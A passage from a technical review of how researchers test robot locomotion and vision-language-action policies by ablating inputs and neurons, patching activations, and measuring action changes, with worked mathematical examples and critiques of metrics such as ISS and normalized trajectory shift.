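| Commanded yaw rate | none listed | 1.00 |

Roll rate is the clearest case. A robot walking straight ahead presumably rolls very little, so its roll rate stays near zero and fixing the reading at zero changes hardly anything. The push makes the body roll fast, and recovery drops to 12% because the controller lacks the reading it needs. The halved correction in the scalar loop also had no visible effect until something moved the robot off its line.

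Undisturbed walking can reveal effects that the push test misses. Holding the vertical component of gravity constant made the robot yaw more in ordinary walking but did not reduce its recoveries from pushes. The push comes from the side, so it hardly tests the pitch signals. With those signals ablated, the robot might well recover much less often when pushed from the front.

The commanded sideways speed and yaw rate are already zero when the robot walks straight ahead, so setting them to zero doesn't change the input, and their recovery rates of 1.00 serve only as a check on the procedure. Ablating the commanded forward speed makes the robot stop. If it begins to stop before the push, the 68% was measured on a robot with a different gait and speed. Rush and colleagues say in one place that the ablations start with the trial and in another that they start with the push, so it's hard to tell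 how much this matters.

Fixing the forward velocity at zero had the most dramatic effect on undisturbed walking. The robot accelerated until it fell. Rush and colleagues attribute this to positive feedback, but the loss of negative feedback is enough to explain it. The command is 2 m/s and the reading is 0 m/s, whatever the robot does. The controller keeps driving the robot forward, and no increase in speed ever reaches it through that input. (Presumably a trial counts as a recovery before the runaway ends in a fall, or the 78% in the table would make little sense.)

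### Walking without memory

The controller's memory holds 256 numbers, 128 "cell" values and 128 "hidden" values. With all of them held at their averages, the robot still walked, at 1.6 m/s. At every time step, the LSTM still computed a new output from the current sensor readings and these constants. The walking rhythm can survive this because the body helps to maintain it. Joint angles indicate how far each leg is through its stride, so a controller that receives them can choose the next torques without a record of the previous ones.

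After a push, memory did matter. The more recurrent neurons Rush and colleagues ablated, the fewer robots recovered.

Controllers without memory can also recover from pushes. An earlier preprint by Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, compared two LSTM controllers with one that had no memory. Among controllers trained without random pushes, the one without memory withstood sideways forces best. When training included pushes, one of the LSTM controllers did better than the one without memory. So a network trained with memory may come to depend on it to recover from pushes, even though another network can recover without it.

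Ablating part of a trained policy tests whether that policy depends on the part, while training new policies without the part tests whether the task requires it. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) gives a protocol for the second test, using groups of outputs instead of memory. The researchers train five policies from scratch, each with one group fixed at a neutral value throughout, so that the remaining outputs can adapt. They then evaluate each policy in 6,000 episodes across a grid of test conditions and add an undisturbed control.

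### Which neurons drive the recovery?

Unlike sensor inputs, recurrent neurons don't have names, and there are too many combinations to test them all. The 128 cell neurons alone can form about 95 billion groups of seven. Rush and colleagues therefore used two methods to choose which neurons to ablate.

One was gradient times input. For a neuron with activation $h_i$ and a torque $a$ at the right hind hip, the score is

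$$c_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial h_i},$$

which estimates, to first order, how much of the torque would vanish if the neuron went to zero. It is a cheap prediction of a one-step effect, computed without any ablation. They looked for neurons whose score after the push differed most from its usual course in normal walking. Among the LSTM's output neurons, which feed the layer that computes the torques, four stood out. Ablating those four cut recovery from 100% to 42%.

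The score worked less well for the values that the LSTM receives from the previous step. For cell neurons, ablating the highest-scoring neurons first did little more damage than ablating neurons at random. For hidden neurons, it did less damage, and robots recovered more often than they did after random ablation.

Rush and colleagues suggest that the scores in these groups were too small to mean much, because the neurons do little to drive the hip. The score also concerns only the torque at one joint, while staying upright takes four legs. A memory neuron may mostly affect the robot through later steps, which the gradient at a single step leaves out.

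The other method was a random search. In 400 parallel trials, each robot lost a different random set of eight neurons as the push hit it. In the next 400 trials, each lost the same set plus eight more, and so on until all 128 were gone. For every neuron they then computed the recovery rate among the trials in which that neuron was ablated. Seven cell neurons had noticeably low rates. Ablating just those seven, in a new test, left a recovery rate of 3%, a level that random ablation did not approach until nearly all 128 cell neurons were gone. (How many trials such a search needs is a statistical question for a later section.)

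The gradient score had selected only two of the seven neurons. The other five apparently matter for recovery without driving the hip movement, so a search that started from the visible reflex would have missed them. The confirmation run makes this a causal result, and because the robot can walk with all its memory held constant, it is less likely that the seven ablations merely broke its ability to walk. But the result is about the seven as a group, so one neuron may account for most of the effect, or several may compensate for one another. It is also about one trained network, whose neurons got their roles from a random starting point, so neuron 13 in a retrained copy may do something else.

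### Brief kicks to the memory

An ablation lasts for the whole trial, but Rush and colleagues also altered the memory briefly and watched how its activity developed afterwards. They chose the directions of these brief changes by principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most during walking. Activity varies most along the first component and much less along the fourth.

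The memory traces a closed curve in each stride. A kick along the first component, given when it pointed along this curve, permanently shifted the activity in time. When the same kick was given at another moment and pointed across the curve, its effect faded. A kick along the fourth component left the activity almost unchanged. The robot kept walking in all three trials.

A simplified model shows why direction matters so much. Let $\theta$ be the position along the curve and $r$ the distance from it:

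$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \omega, \qquad r_{t+1} = (1-k)\,r_t.$$

A kick across the curve changes $r$, which shrinks back to zero if $k$ is 0.5, for example, but a kick along the curve changes $\theta$, and nothing in the equations reverses that change. A walking robot doesn't need to correct its phase unless something external sets the timing, because a stride that starts 40 milliseconds early is as good as one that starts on time.

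If an edit harmlessly shifts the phase of the gait, measuring the distance between the edited and unedited rollouts at every timestep makes the shift look like a lasting effect. Aligning the rollouts by footfalls instead of by time avoids this problem, but it also hides the phase shift, which is a real effect of the edit.

An edit that only shifts the phase of the gait could appear to destroy the robot's balance if the push comes at a fixed clock time. A stride at 2 m/s takes about 435 milliseconds, and delaying the push by 200 milliseconds lowered recovery from 98% to 5%. Rush and colleagues trigger the push when two particular feet land. This avoids the problem as long as the trigger follows the edited robot's feet and not a schedule taken from the unedited robot.

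### Erasing the memory of a humanoid

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite about memory in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, a more recent preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. They tested a controller for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that sets targets for 15 leg and waist joints 50 times a second. The controller's memory consists of 3,609 numbers labeled as fruit-fly neurons.

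Without edits, the controller completed 61 of 63 combinations of terrain, speed and starting direction. Success meant staying up for 12 seconds and covering at least 70% of the commanded distance. Guan and colleagues took the 21 combinations in which the robot starts facing straight ahead and set the entire memory to zero before every controller step. Successes fell from 19 to none, and every run ended after 1.14 to 1.30 seconds, or about 60 controller steps.

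Why did the quadruped walk without memory when the humanoid couldn't? Two legs are less stable than four, but the controllers and the ablations differ too. The quadruped's controller receives the body's velocity directly. The humanoid's does not, so it may need memory to estimate how fast it is moving. And resetting memory to zero does more than erase the past. The memory follows

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,h_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_t W + u_t B + b),$$

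where $u_t$ is the encoded input, $W$, $B$ and $b$ are fixed weights, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\alpha$ lies between 0.15 and 0.71 depending on the neuron. With $h_t = 0$ at every step, only $\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_t B + b)$ remains. A neuron with $\alpha = 0.15$ then never gets past 15% of the value to which the same steady input would otherwise have raised it, even if the other neurons contributed nothing. The reset therefore also weakens the signals from which the controller computes its joint targets. The falls establish that this controller needs its recurrent state, but they don't separate the loss of information from the loss of signal strength. Holding the memory at its average, as Rush and colleagues did, would be a useful comparison.

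Guan and colleagues also ran single-step tests. They took 252 recorded states from the 21 unedited rollouts, one every 50 steps, and made six different substitutions at each, for 1,512 extra network calls. None of the resulting actions reached the robot. For each call, they measured the largest change in any of the 15 outputs.

| Substitution | Median largest change in an output | Tested in rollouts? |
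|---|---|---|
| Recurrent motor memory set to zero | 2.436 (without starting states) | yes, 0 of 21 succeed |
| Body readings and commands set to zero | 1.507 | no |
| Depth image replaced (three versions) | 0 in every call | no |
| Memory of the depth-processing branch set to zero | 0 in every call | no |

For the motor memory, both kinds of test agree. A change of 2.436 moves a joint target by about 0.6 radians, or 35 degrees, which is a large shift. But Guan and colleagues needed the rollouts to learn that the robot would fall within 1.3 seconds, because they could not have predicted this from the size of the change alone.

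The depth results show that a single-step comparison is far more informative when the change is exactly zero than when it is merely small. If an edit changes neither the action nor any part of the memory that could affect later actions at any step, the edited rollout must match the unedited one, so there is no need to run it. In support of this, Guan and colleagues logged the depth branch's output, which was zero in all 37,785 calls of the unedited rollouts.

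The evidence supports only the claim that the branch was inactive under the conditions of the study, which is also how Guan and colleagues describe it. The branch has its own memory, which built up while the controller received a constant artificial depth image, and each test changed the image for a single call. Several seconds of a different image might move that memory to a state in which the branch does produce output, but no rollout tested this.

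The success criterion could also miss an edit that only made the robot drift. One unedited run ended 3.17 metres to the side, outside the obstacle course, and still counted as a success.

### Activating units and shuffling signals

Well before these studies, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, held single units of a running policy at chosen values, roughly the reverse of an ablation. They first recorded five episodes and compared how the frequencies in each unit's activity and in each body quantity, such as yaw rate, changed over time. For each quantity, they used the best-matching unit to control it. They used the timing of the two signals to determine whether a positive value should raise or lower the quantity, and usually found the right strength by trial and error.

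A simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, was trained only to move forward, but it crouched, jumped and did backflips when a person activated combinations of its units. A quadruped that had no information about its surroundings covered 6.6 metres of an obstacle course by itself and 16.9 metres with a person operating its units. A policy trained on that course with vision covered 18.6 metres.

Li and colleagues switched off the heading command on an ANYmal and used a feedback controller to set the yaw unit's value from the heading error. The robot followed a target heading about as precisely as with ordinary commands.

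The frequency matching is only a correlation, so the causal evidence comes from overriding the unit. *SleepWalking* (2026), by contrast, includes no such intervention. It reports that a linear readout recovers the direction of gravity from a late layer of a quadruped's walking policy with an $R^2$ of 0.85, but testing whether the actions depend on that information would require editing it in the layer.

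The heading experiment shows that the unit can turn the robot. It is weaker evidence about how the policy normally turns, because the feedback controller would correct for a unit that acted too strongly or too weakly, so almost any unit with a consistent effect on yaw might have worked. One way to test whether the policy needs the unit to turn would be to ablate it and give the robot an ordinary turning command.

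Another alternative to ablation avoids strange values by borrowing real ones. Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, studied policies that imitate recorded human and dog movements. Two encoders summarize the movement for the policy, one built for periodic patterns and one for everything else. Heyrman and colleagues ran 1,000 robots in parallel, each with a different movement or at a different point in it, and shuffled one encoder's outputs among them at every step. Each robot thus received a value that the encoder had really produced, but for another robot. (The sequence of values is still unnatural, because it jumps to another movement 50 times a second.)

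On the humanoid, shuffling the periodic encoder left the average joint error unchanged at 0.204 radians, while shuffling the other encoder raised it to 0.223. The quadruped relied mainly on the periodic encoder. Shuffling that encoder raised the robot's error from 0.105 to 0.147, while shuffling the other raised it only to 0.109. These results come from one trained policy per robot.

The quadruped's survival rate unexpectedly rose from 89.5% without an edit to 99.5% with both encoders shuffled. Perhaps the robot attempts fewer risky movements when it has no usable movement to copy. An experimenter who counted only falls would conclude that the encoders do harm, even though the robot can't do its job properly without them.

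### What undisturbed walking can reveal

When an edit changes the gait itself, an undisturbed rollout is enough to show the effect, without pushing the robot. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), a fixed model of a nerve circuit drives a simulated rat through trained modules. Silencing two of the circuit's cell types, V0v and V0d, replaced the trot with a bound, in which the left and right legs move together. The bound is also the only coordinated gait in mice that lack both cell types. A switch to a particular gait is a more specific result than a fall would have been.

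Ablating a controller can easily make undisturbed walking collapse, but the collapse is hard to interpret. *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control* (2026) reports that silencing a random half of the neuron groups in a humanoid's walking controller abruptly ended its walking rhythm. This confirms that the network drives the legs, but doesn't show what any particular group does.

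A null result means little if the signal hardly varied. An experimenter can easily check for this by recording the signal during ordinary walking and after a push, then comparing the two ranges. This check would probably have revealed the problem with the roll rate.

A push tests the edit in more of the states where it could affect walking, but only for one push direction and one point in the stride. So Rush and colleagues can claim only that this controller walks at 2 m/s on flat ground without the roll-rate reading, and usually falls without it if a strong sideways push comes just as the left front and right hind feet land.

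## What can be measured when the output is a set of numbers?

A single prediction from a robot policy is a set of numbers, such as the joint targets for Guan and colleagues' humanoid. Falls are easy to count, but you can't count them from a single prediction. The effects of patching are easier to measure in language models, where the output is a choice between words.

### What a vocabulary provides

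In the test with the Louvre and the Colosseum, the sign of the difference between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" shows which answer the model favours. The values of this difference in the two unpatched runs set a scale, so an experimenter can report that a patch moved the model halfway from one answer to the other. A policy that outputs a joint angle of 0.42 radians gives no score to 0.43 or any other angle, so an experimenter can't calculate a difference in scores.

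An experimenter can also use a language model's vocabulary to name its internal directions, by multiplying a direction by the matrix that computes the word scores and listing the words it makes more likely. The vision-language part of a VLA inherits a vocabulary. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Häon and colleagues that uses this vocabulary to group internal directions by meaning and then steers the robot with them. In the action expert, a direction translates only into small changes to the commands, such as 0.02 more at joint 3 and 0.05 less at joint 5. No ordinary word describes this combination, which may raise the hand in one posture and turn it in another.

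The version of π0.5 that Zhang and colleagues tested predicts seven joint angles and a gripper command for each of 16 future steps. These numbers don't share a unit, so it isn't obvious how to weigh a change in the elbow angle against a change in the gripper command.

Different commands can also produce the same motion. Take a flat arm with two links of 30 cm each. With the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, the hand is 30 cm out and 30 cm up. With the shoulder at 90° and the elbow at −90°, it is in exactly the same place. The commands differ by 90° at one joint and 180° at the other, and the hand's position doesn't differ at all. (An arm with seven joints can go further and swing its elbow while the hand stays still.)

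OpenVLA does have scores, one for each bin of an action dimension. Subtracting one bin's score from another's can reveal a change too small to switch the chosen bin. In the landmark test, the prompts determine which words to compare, but nothing similar determines which bins to compare here. Bins 140 and 141 stand for nearly the same motion, yet in the scores a shift from 140 to 141 looks no different from a shift from 140 to 20. The tokens' original meanings don't help, because OpenVLA overwrote the least-used tokens regardless of meaning.

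### Subtracting one action from another

Write $a$ for the unedited action and $a'$ for the edited one. The per-dimension change $a'_i - a_i$ keeps the sign and the unit, but for a chunk of 16 steps with eight numbers each it is a list of 128 entries. The squared difference

$$\|a'-a\|^2 = \sum_i (a'_i - a_i)^2$$

condenses the list into one number and loses the direction. Cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,a') = \frac{a\cdot a'}{\|a\|\,\|a'\|},$$

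keeps some information about direction and loses the size. If the numbers are joint speeds, an edit that doubles all of them leaves the cosine at 1. And when the robot is almost standing still, a trivial change can swing the cosine from 1 to −1.

Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, deal with the units by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$D(a,a') = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i-a'_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}.$$

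This makes the dimensions comparable but introduces another weighting. A joint that rarely moves has a small $\sigma_i$, so a small change there gets a large weight.

Jin, Liang and Shen use a control to decide how large $D$ must be to be meaningful. They keep the camera image and the robot's state fixed and change only the instruction. First they reword it without altering its meaning and take the 95th percentile of the resulting $D$ as their threshold, which is 2.285 for OpenVLA. Then they ask for a different object in 600 simulated scenes, for example a ramekin instead of a black bowl.

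The new target changed OpenVLA's action by 1.268 on average, while rewording alone changed it by 1.108. Only 6.8% of the new targets exceeded the threshold, compared with about 5% expected if the target mattered no more than the wording. Octo, another open-source policy, exceeded its own threshold in 42.7% of cases, so the test can detect a response to the target.

A change above the threshold may still point the wrong way. For this, Jin, Liang and Shen use cosines in physical space. Let $v$ be the part of the action that moves the hand, and let $r$ be the straight line from the hand to an object. The score for that object is

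$$c(r) = \frac{v\cdot r}{\|v\|\,\|r\|},$$

which is 1 if the hand heads directly for the object and −1 if it heads directly away. If the requested object scores higher than a competing one by more than a set margin, the action counts as aimed at the requested object. On 600 instructions such as "pick up the object to the right of the black bowl", a version of OpenVLA trained on similar tasks aimed at the requested object in 54.5% of cases, at the competing one in 28.5%, and clearly at neither in the rest. The check requires known object positions, which a simulator provides, and it leaves out rotation and the gripper. It would also mark down a sensible detour around an obstacle.

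### When a squared difference is more than a distance

A language model's output is a probability distribution over words. The usual measure of how far an edit shifts a distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log p(a) - \log q(a)$ over outputs $a$ drawn from the unedited distribution $p$, where $q$ is the edited distribution. Computing it doesn't require choosing units or competing words, which makes it attractive for robots too. The squared action difference is equivalent to it under one assumption about the policy.

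The assumption is that the policy's actions are Gaussian around a mean, with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension. Let the edit move the mean from $\mu$ to $\mu'$. The normalizing constants of $p$ and $q$ are equal, so they cancel:

$$\log p(a) - \log q(a) = \frac{\|a-\mu'\|^2 - \|a-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Now write $a = \mu + e$, where the noise $e$ averages zero. The numerator becomes

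$$\|e + \mu - \mu'\|^2 - \|e\|^2 = 2\,e\cdot(\mu-\mu') + \|\mu-\mu'\|^2.$$

The first term averages out, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{\|\mu-\mu'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

So the KL divergence is the squared difference between the mean actions multiplied by the constant $1/(2\sigma^2)$, and both rank edits the same way. If each dimension has its own fixed variance, the squared differences must be weighted by $1/\sigma_i^2$ before they are summed. This weighted sum is similar but not identical to $D^2$ above, because $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the policy's actions at one observation, whereas an action's overall spread also includes ordinary variation between situations.

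The equivalence fails when an edit changes the variance, because the mean can stay the same while the distribution widens. It fails more badly when the policy has several good options. Suppose a policy passes an obstacle 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, each half of the time, and an edit makes it drive straight at the obstacle. The mean action is zero before and after the edit, so the squared difference of the means is zero, even though no edited action resembles any unedited one.

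Flow-matching models don't satisfy the assumption either. They turn starting noise $x_0$ into an action, $a = G(x_0, o)$, and the resulting actions can have any distribution, including one with several peaks. An experimenter who reuses the noise measures how far the action moves for a given $x_0$. That is a sound measurement of change, but it is not a KL divergence. Consider an edit that sends right every starting noise that used to lead left, and the other way round. Every action moves by 20 cm, and the KL divergence is zero because the policy still goes left half of the time. (Averaged over $x_0$, the squared difference with shared noise is an upper bound on a different quantity, the squared Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far actions must move to turn one distribution into the other.)

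### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang and colleagues built a measure on this equivalence and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) estimates how much each region of the camera images influences a VLA's actions. It edits the input instead of internal activations, but the output poses the same problem. For token $i$, which may be an image patch or a word,

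$$\mathrm{ISS}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid X_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid \tilde X_t^{(i)})\big)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $X_t$ its input at step $t$, and $\tilde X_t^{(i)}$ the same input with token $i$ replaced by an average one.

With three camera views of 16 × 16 patches each, replacing one patch at a time would take 768 predictions per frame. So Zhang and colleagues draw 100 random masks, each of which blurs a random selection of patches, and compare the action predicted from each masked frame with the action predicted from the original. A patch's score is

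$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(1-m_i^{(k)}\big)\,\|a^{(k)}-a\|^2,$$

where $m_i^{(k)}$ is 0 if mask $k$ blurs the patch and 1 if it doesn't, $1-p$ is the probability of blurring, and $N$ is the number of masks. In other words, the score estimates the average action change over the masks that hide the patch. The 100 masks take 5.18 seconds per frame, compared with 0.079 for one prediction.

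This score ranks patches well but is a poor estimate of how much each patch affects the action. Suppose only one patch matters, blurring it changes the action by a squared difference of 1, and each mask blurs any given patch with probability 0.3. The important patch then scores 1, and every other patch scores 0.3 despite having no effect, because 30% of the masks that blur it also blur the important patch.

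Interpreting the squared change in action as a KL divergence is doubtful for π0.5, the model Zhang and colleagues tested, because it generates actions by flow matching. They limit the equivalence to policies with one dominant course of action and accept that averaging would otherwise mix competing options. The squared change is still informative enough without the KL interpretation, provided the starting noise is the same for every mask.

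They also computed every comparison on recorded trajectories. Otherwise, they argue, errors would compound as the trajectories diverged, and the effect on the current decision could no longer be isolated. This is correct, and it means that ISS measures effects only along the recorded path. Squaring also removes the sign of each change, which matters in a rollout. In the scalar loop, the constant push of 0.1 and the alternating push of ±0.1 both contribute 0.01 at every step, so their scores are identical. In the rollout, the constant push moves the robot's resting point, while the alternating push only makes the robot swing around its line.

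To test whether the score relates to the robot's performance, Zhang and colleagues computed the share of the top-scoring 10% of patches that lies in regions irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distractor objects. They then ran π0.5 in simulation on 41 tasks, 25 trials each, with five random seeds. This share correlated with the success rate at −0.77, so the policy tended to succeed less often on tasks where it relied more on the background.

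The 10% cutoff gave the strongest correlation of the five tested, so the result is a little overstated. A bigger worry is that the 41 tasks include 18 from the training set, with a success rate of 59%, and 23 new ones, with a success rate of 24%. If novelty makes a policy both rely more on the background and fail more often, the pooled correlation would appear even if the score predicted nothing within either group. The researchers also did not reduce the reliance on the background to test whether success would rise. The result suggests that measurements on recorded frames carry some information about rollouts, but it is a correlation across tasks and does not show that relying on the background causes failure.

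Zhang and colleagues also report that changes in the action correlate more strongly with changes in ISS maps than with changes in attention maps. Under three kinds of image perturbation, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS maps and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention maps. ISS is computed from action changes, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

### Giving the difference a direction

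*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), a patching study of three VLAs, sets up a contrast similar to the one between Paris and Rome. An apple and a banana lie in different places. In the original run, the instruction is to pick up the apple, and in the reference run, the scene is the same but the instruction is to pick up the banana. The two objects correspond to the two words, and the study measures how far a patch moves the original run towards the reference.

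The researchers first convert the predicted commands into positions of the hand by forward kinematics, the geometry that gives the hand's position for any set of joint angles. This takes care of the units and of the elbow. With $\tau_o$, $\tau_{\text{patch}}$ and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ for the original, patched and reference trajectories, each a long vector of positions, the normalized trajectory shift is

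$$E = \frac{(\tau_{\text{patch}}-\tau_o)\cdot(\tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_o)}{\|\tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_o\|^2}.$$

A patch with no effect gives $E = 0$, and one that reproduces the reference gives $E = 1$. A negative value means the patch moved the output away from the reference, and a value above 1 means it overshot.

Take a single position to see how it works. Suppose the reference instruction moves the hand by (10, 0) cm and the patch moves it by (6, 8) cm. Then

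$$E = \frac{6\times10 + 8\times0}{10^2} = 0.6.$$

A patch that moved the hand by (6, 0) cm would also give $E = 0.6$. The first patch's 8 cm of sideways error does not affect $E$, although it could easily make the gripper miss both objects. Cosine similarity distinguishes the two patches (0.6 for the first and 1 for the second), but it would also give 1 for a shift of only (0.1, 0) cm. $E$ is the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths.

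The researchers recognize this blind spot and also report the root-mean-square distance between the patched and original trajectories in millimetres. This distance is 100 mm for the first patch in the example and 60 mm for the second. With both measures, the researchers find the same narrow band of layers in each model. The next section compares this result with rollouts.

Reusing the starting noise matters even more for $E$ than for a plain difference, because $\tau_o$ appears in both factors of the numerator. Suppose neither the patch nor the new instruction has any effect, and the three trajectories differ only through independent noise with variance $s^2$ in each of $n$ coordinates. The numerator then averages $ns^2$ and the denominator $2ns^2$, so $E$ is near 0.5 even though the patch does nothing. The study uses the same noise in all three runs, and it repeats the patches made inside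 the vision-language model with eight different noise draws.

A small denominator can also make $E$ misleading. If the reference instruction moves the hand by only half a centimetre, a stray shift of one centimetre in the same direction gives $E = 2$. The study avoids this by placing the two objects in separate locations and patching at the first step of each episode, when both are in view and the robot has not yet committed to either.

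Forward kinematics discards useful information along with the redundancy. The trajectories contain only positions, so a patch that closed the gripper too early or swung the elbow into a shelf would leave $E$ at zero. The trajectory is also computed as if the arm carried out its commands exactly. No robot executes it, so $E$ measures a one-step effect, spread over a chunk of actions.

### Predicting a patch from a gradient

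Every patch costs another prediction, and the number of layers, positions and scenes multiplies quickly. Attribution patching estimates all the patches at once. For an activation $h$ and a measure $M$ of the output, it replaces the true effect of the patch with a straight-line prediction:

$$M(h^{\text{clean}}) - M(h^{\text{corrupt}}) \approx (h^{\text{clean}}-h^{\text{corrupt}})\cdot\nabla_h M(h^{\text{corrupt}}).$$

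Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients, for any number of layers. The gradient-times-input score that Rush and colleagues used on their quadruped works the same way, with zero as the replacement value.

Wulff and Cangelosi checked these predictions against real patches in the action modules of GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. For the corrupted runs, they altered the instructions, for example by substituting synonyms, reversing directions or leaving the instruction empty. They used the flow-matching error against the demonstration as $M$.

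| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The gradient shortcut works for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5, none of the correlations is statistically significant, and using gradients to choose which layers to patch would have been little better than choosing at random. The worst failures came when an instruction said "right" instead of "left". At four layers of π0.5, the gradient predicted a positive effect of 0.0002 to 0.0013, but the actual patch had a negative effect of 0.05 to 0.35.

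Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that departures from a straight line accumulate over the layers after the patch. That can't be the whole explanation, because GR00T N1.7's action module has 32 layers and π0.5's has 18.

Even in a linear network, the choice of $M$ can give the gradient's prediction the wrong sign. Suppose the demonstrated value of an output is 1, so the error is $(x-1)^2$, and a patch moves $x$ from 0 to 3. The slope at 0 is −2, so the gradient predicts that the error will fall by 6, but it rises from 1 to 4. It is not known whether this kind of overshoot contributed to the reversed signs in π0.5.

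The squared action difference is an even worse target for attribution patching. It has its minimum at the unedited action, where its gradient is zero, so attribution patching from the unedited run predicts no effect for any component. Gradient methods need a signed measure, such as one joint's torque or $E$, which changes in proportion to the shift of the trajectory.

Error measured against a demonstration can also rise when the policy follows the instruction correctly. If the demonstration went left and the instruction is changed to "right", the error goes up when the policy goes right. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore claim only that the wording influences the action, and leave open whether the model interprets it correctly.

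### A patch with little to transfer

Jin, Liang and Shen also ran a small patching experiment on OpenVLA, which shows how these measures can be misread. In 100 scenes, they recorded layer 16 activations under an instruction naming a new target and copied them into a run with the original instruction. A linear readout identified the requested target from that layer without error, which might suggest that the patch would redirect the arm.

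The patched action crossed the threshold for a meaningful change in only 7% of the scenes, and it moved towards the action for the new target in only 37%. On average, the patch moved the action by 1.135$D$, almost as far as the new instruction did (1.290$D$). But the patched action was slightly farther from the action for the new target (1.344$D$) than the original action was.

If we treat the three averages as the sides of one triangle, which is only a rough approximation, the formula for $E$ gives 0.34. Three unrelated actions at equal distances from one another would score 0.5, so 0.34 does not by itself show that the patch moved the action a third of the way.

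Jin, Liang and Shen call the experiment preliminary and do not conclude that OpenVLA encodes the target in layer 16 but does not use it. They are right not to, because even changing the instruction itself, as in the donor runs, crossed the threshold in just 8% of these scenes. A patch that perfectly transferred the new instruction's influence would also have scored 8%, only one point more than the patch they tried.

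## Do single-step tests agree with rollouts?

The patching experiment on OpenVLA measured only predicted actions, with no rollout to test whether the patched policy would pick up a different object. Other experiments have compared measurements on recorded data with what the robot did when the altered policy ran. In some of them, the policy failed completely when it ran, though the measurements on recorded data did not indicate that it would.

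### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

The widest gap comes from the test in which Jin and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. They ran the altered policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, with 10 rollouts per task. The variance explained is a measure of how closely the reconstruction matches the original activations, and it comes from recordings alone. These are some of their results:

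| Where the reconstruction went in | Variance explained | Success, unedited | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

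The reconstruction in the last row loses about forty times as much variance as the one at OpenVLA's layer 16, yet it doesn't lower the success rate. A badly trained autoencoder probably doesn't explain OpenVLA's failures. Retraining the layer 31 autoencoder with different random seeds gave about 32% success each time on one group of tasks, compared with 76% for the unedited policy.

Jin and colleagues blame the way OpenVLA outputs its actions. A small error can tip any of an action's seven tokens into another bin. The robot then ends up in a slightly different place, and the errors compound. Failed rollouts typically collapse to actions near zero and stay there. Such a stall sustains itself, because an arm that doesn't move leaves the camera image unchanged, and a policy without memory that always picks the highest-scoring bin will compute the same action again. π0.5 outputs real numbers,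 so a small error in its activations tends to shift the action only slightly. (It also starts every chunk from fresh noise, which might help it out of a stall.)

Grant and colleagues saw the same failure when reconstructions reduced OpenVLA's success to zero at every layer except the last. They then tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version with the same 7-billion-parameter language model that outputs actions as real numbers, and it succeeded in 99.2% of rollouts with a reconstruction in place. They conclude that the action format determines whether such edits are possible. The comparison supports this but doesn't isolate the format's effect, because OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight actions in one pass, while OpenVLA generates one token after another.

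Neither study reports how much the reconstructions changed the action on a recorded observation, so the collapse might have little to do with feedback. The first action could already have been wrong, since a reconstruction can match the activations closely and still lose what the action depends on. Suppose an activation has two components, one with a variance of 999 and one with a variance of 1, and the action depends only on the second. A reconstruction that dropped the second component would still explain 99.9% of the variance.

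Another test by Jin and colleagues suggests that something like this happens in OpenVLA. They trained a classifier on each rollout's average activations to predict whether the rollout had succeeded. On one group of tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.976 with the original activations but only 0.794 with the autoencoder's features (chance is 0.5), so the features had lost information related to success.

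Comparing the policy's actions on recorded observations with and without the reconstruction would help settle the question. If the actions hardly differed, the feedback loop must have turned small errors into failure. If they differed a lot, a single-step test would have revealed the problem, and only variance explained was misleading.

### What averaging removes

π0.5's action expert has 50 positions, one for each action in the chunk. Grant and colleagues averaged the activations over these positions, trained autoencoders on the averages, and used the reconstructions in place of the original activations. Success fell from 89.9% to 3.3% across LIBERO's four groups of tasks, although $R^2$, another name for the share of variance explained, stayed above 0.95.

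They attribute the failure to the loss of differences between positions, which distinguish approaching an object from handling it and finishing the task. If an activation is +1 while the hand descends and −1 over an equally long part of the chunk while it lifts, the average is zero, which indicates neither movement. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct these averages, so if they also computed $R^2$ on them, it could not measure the loss of information from averaging.

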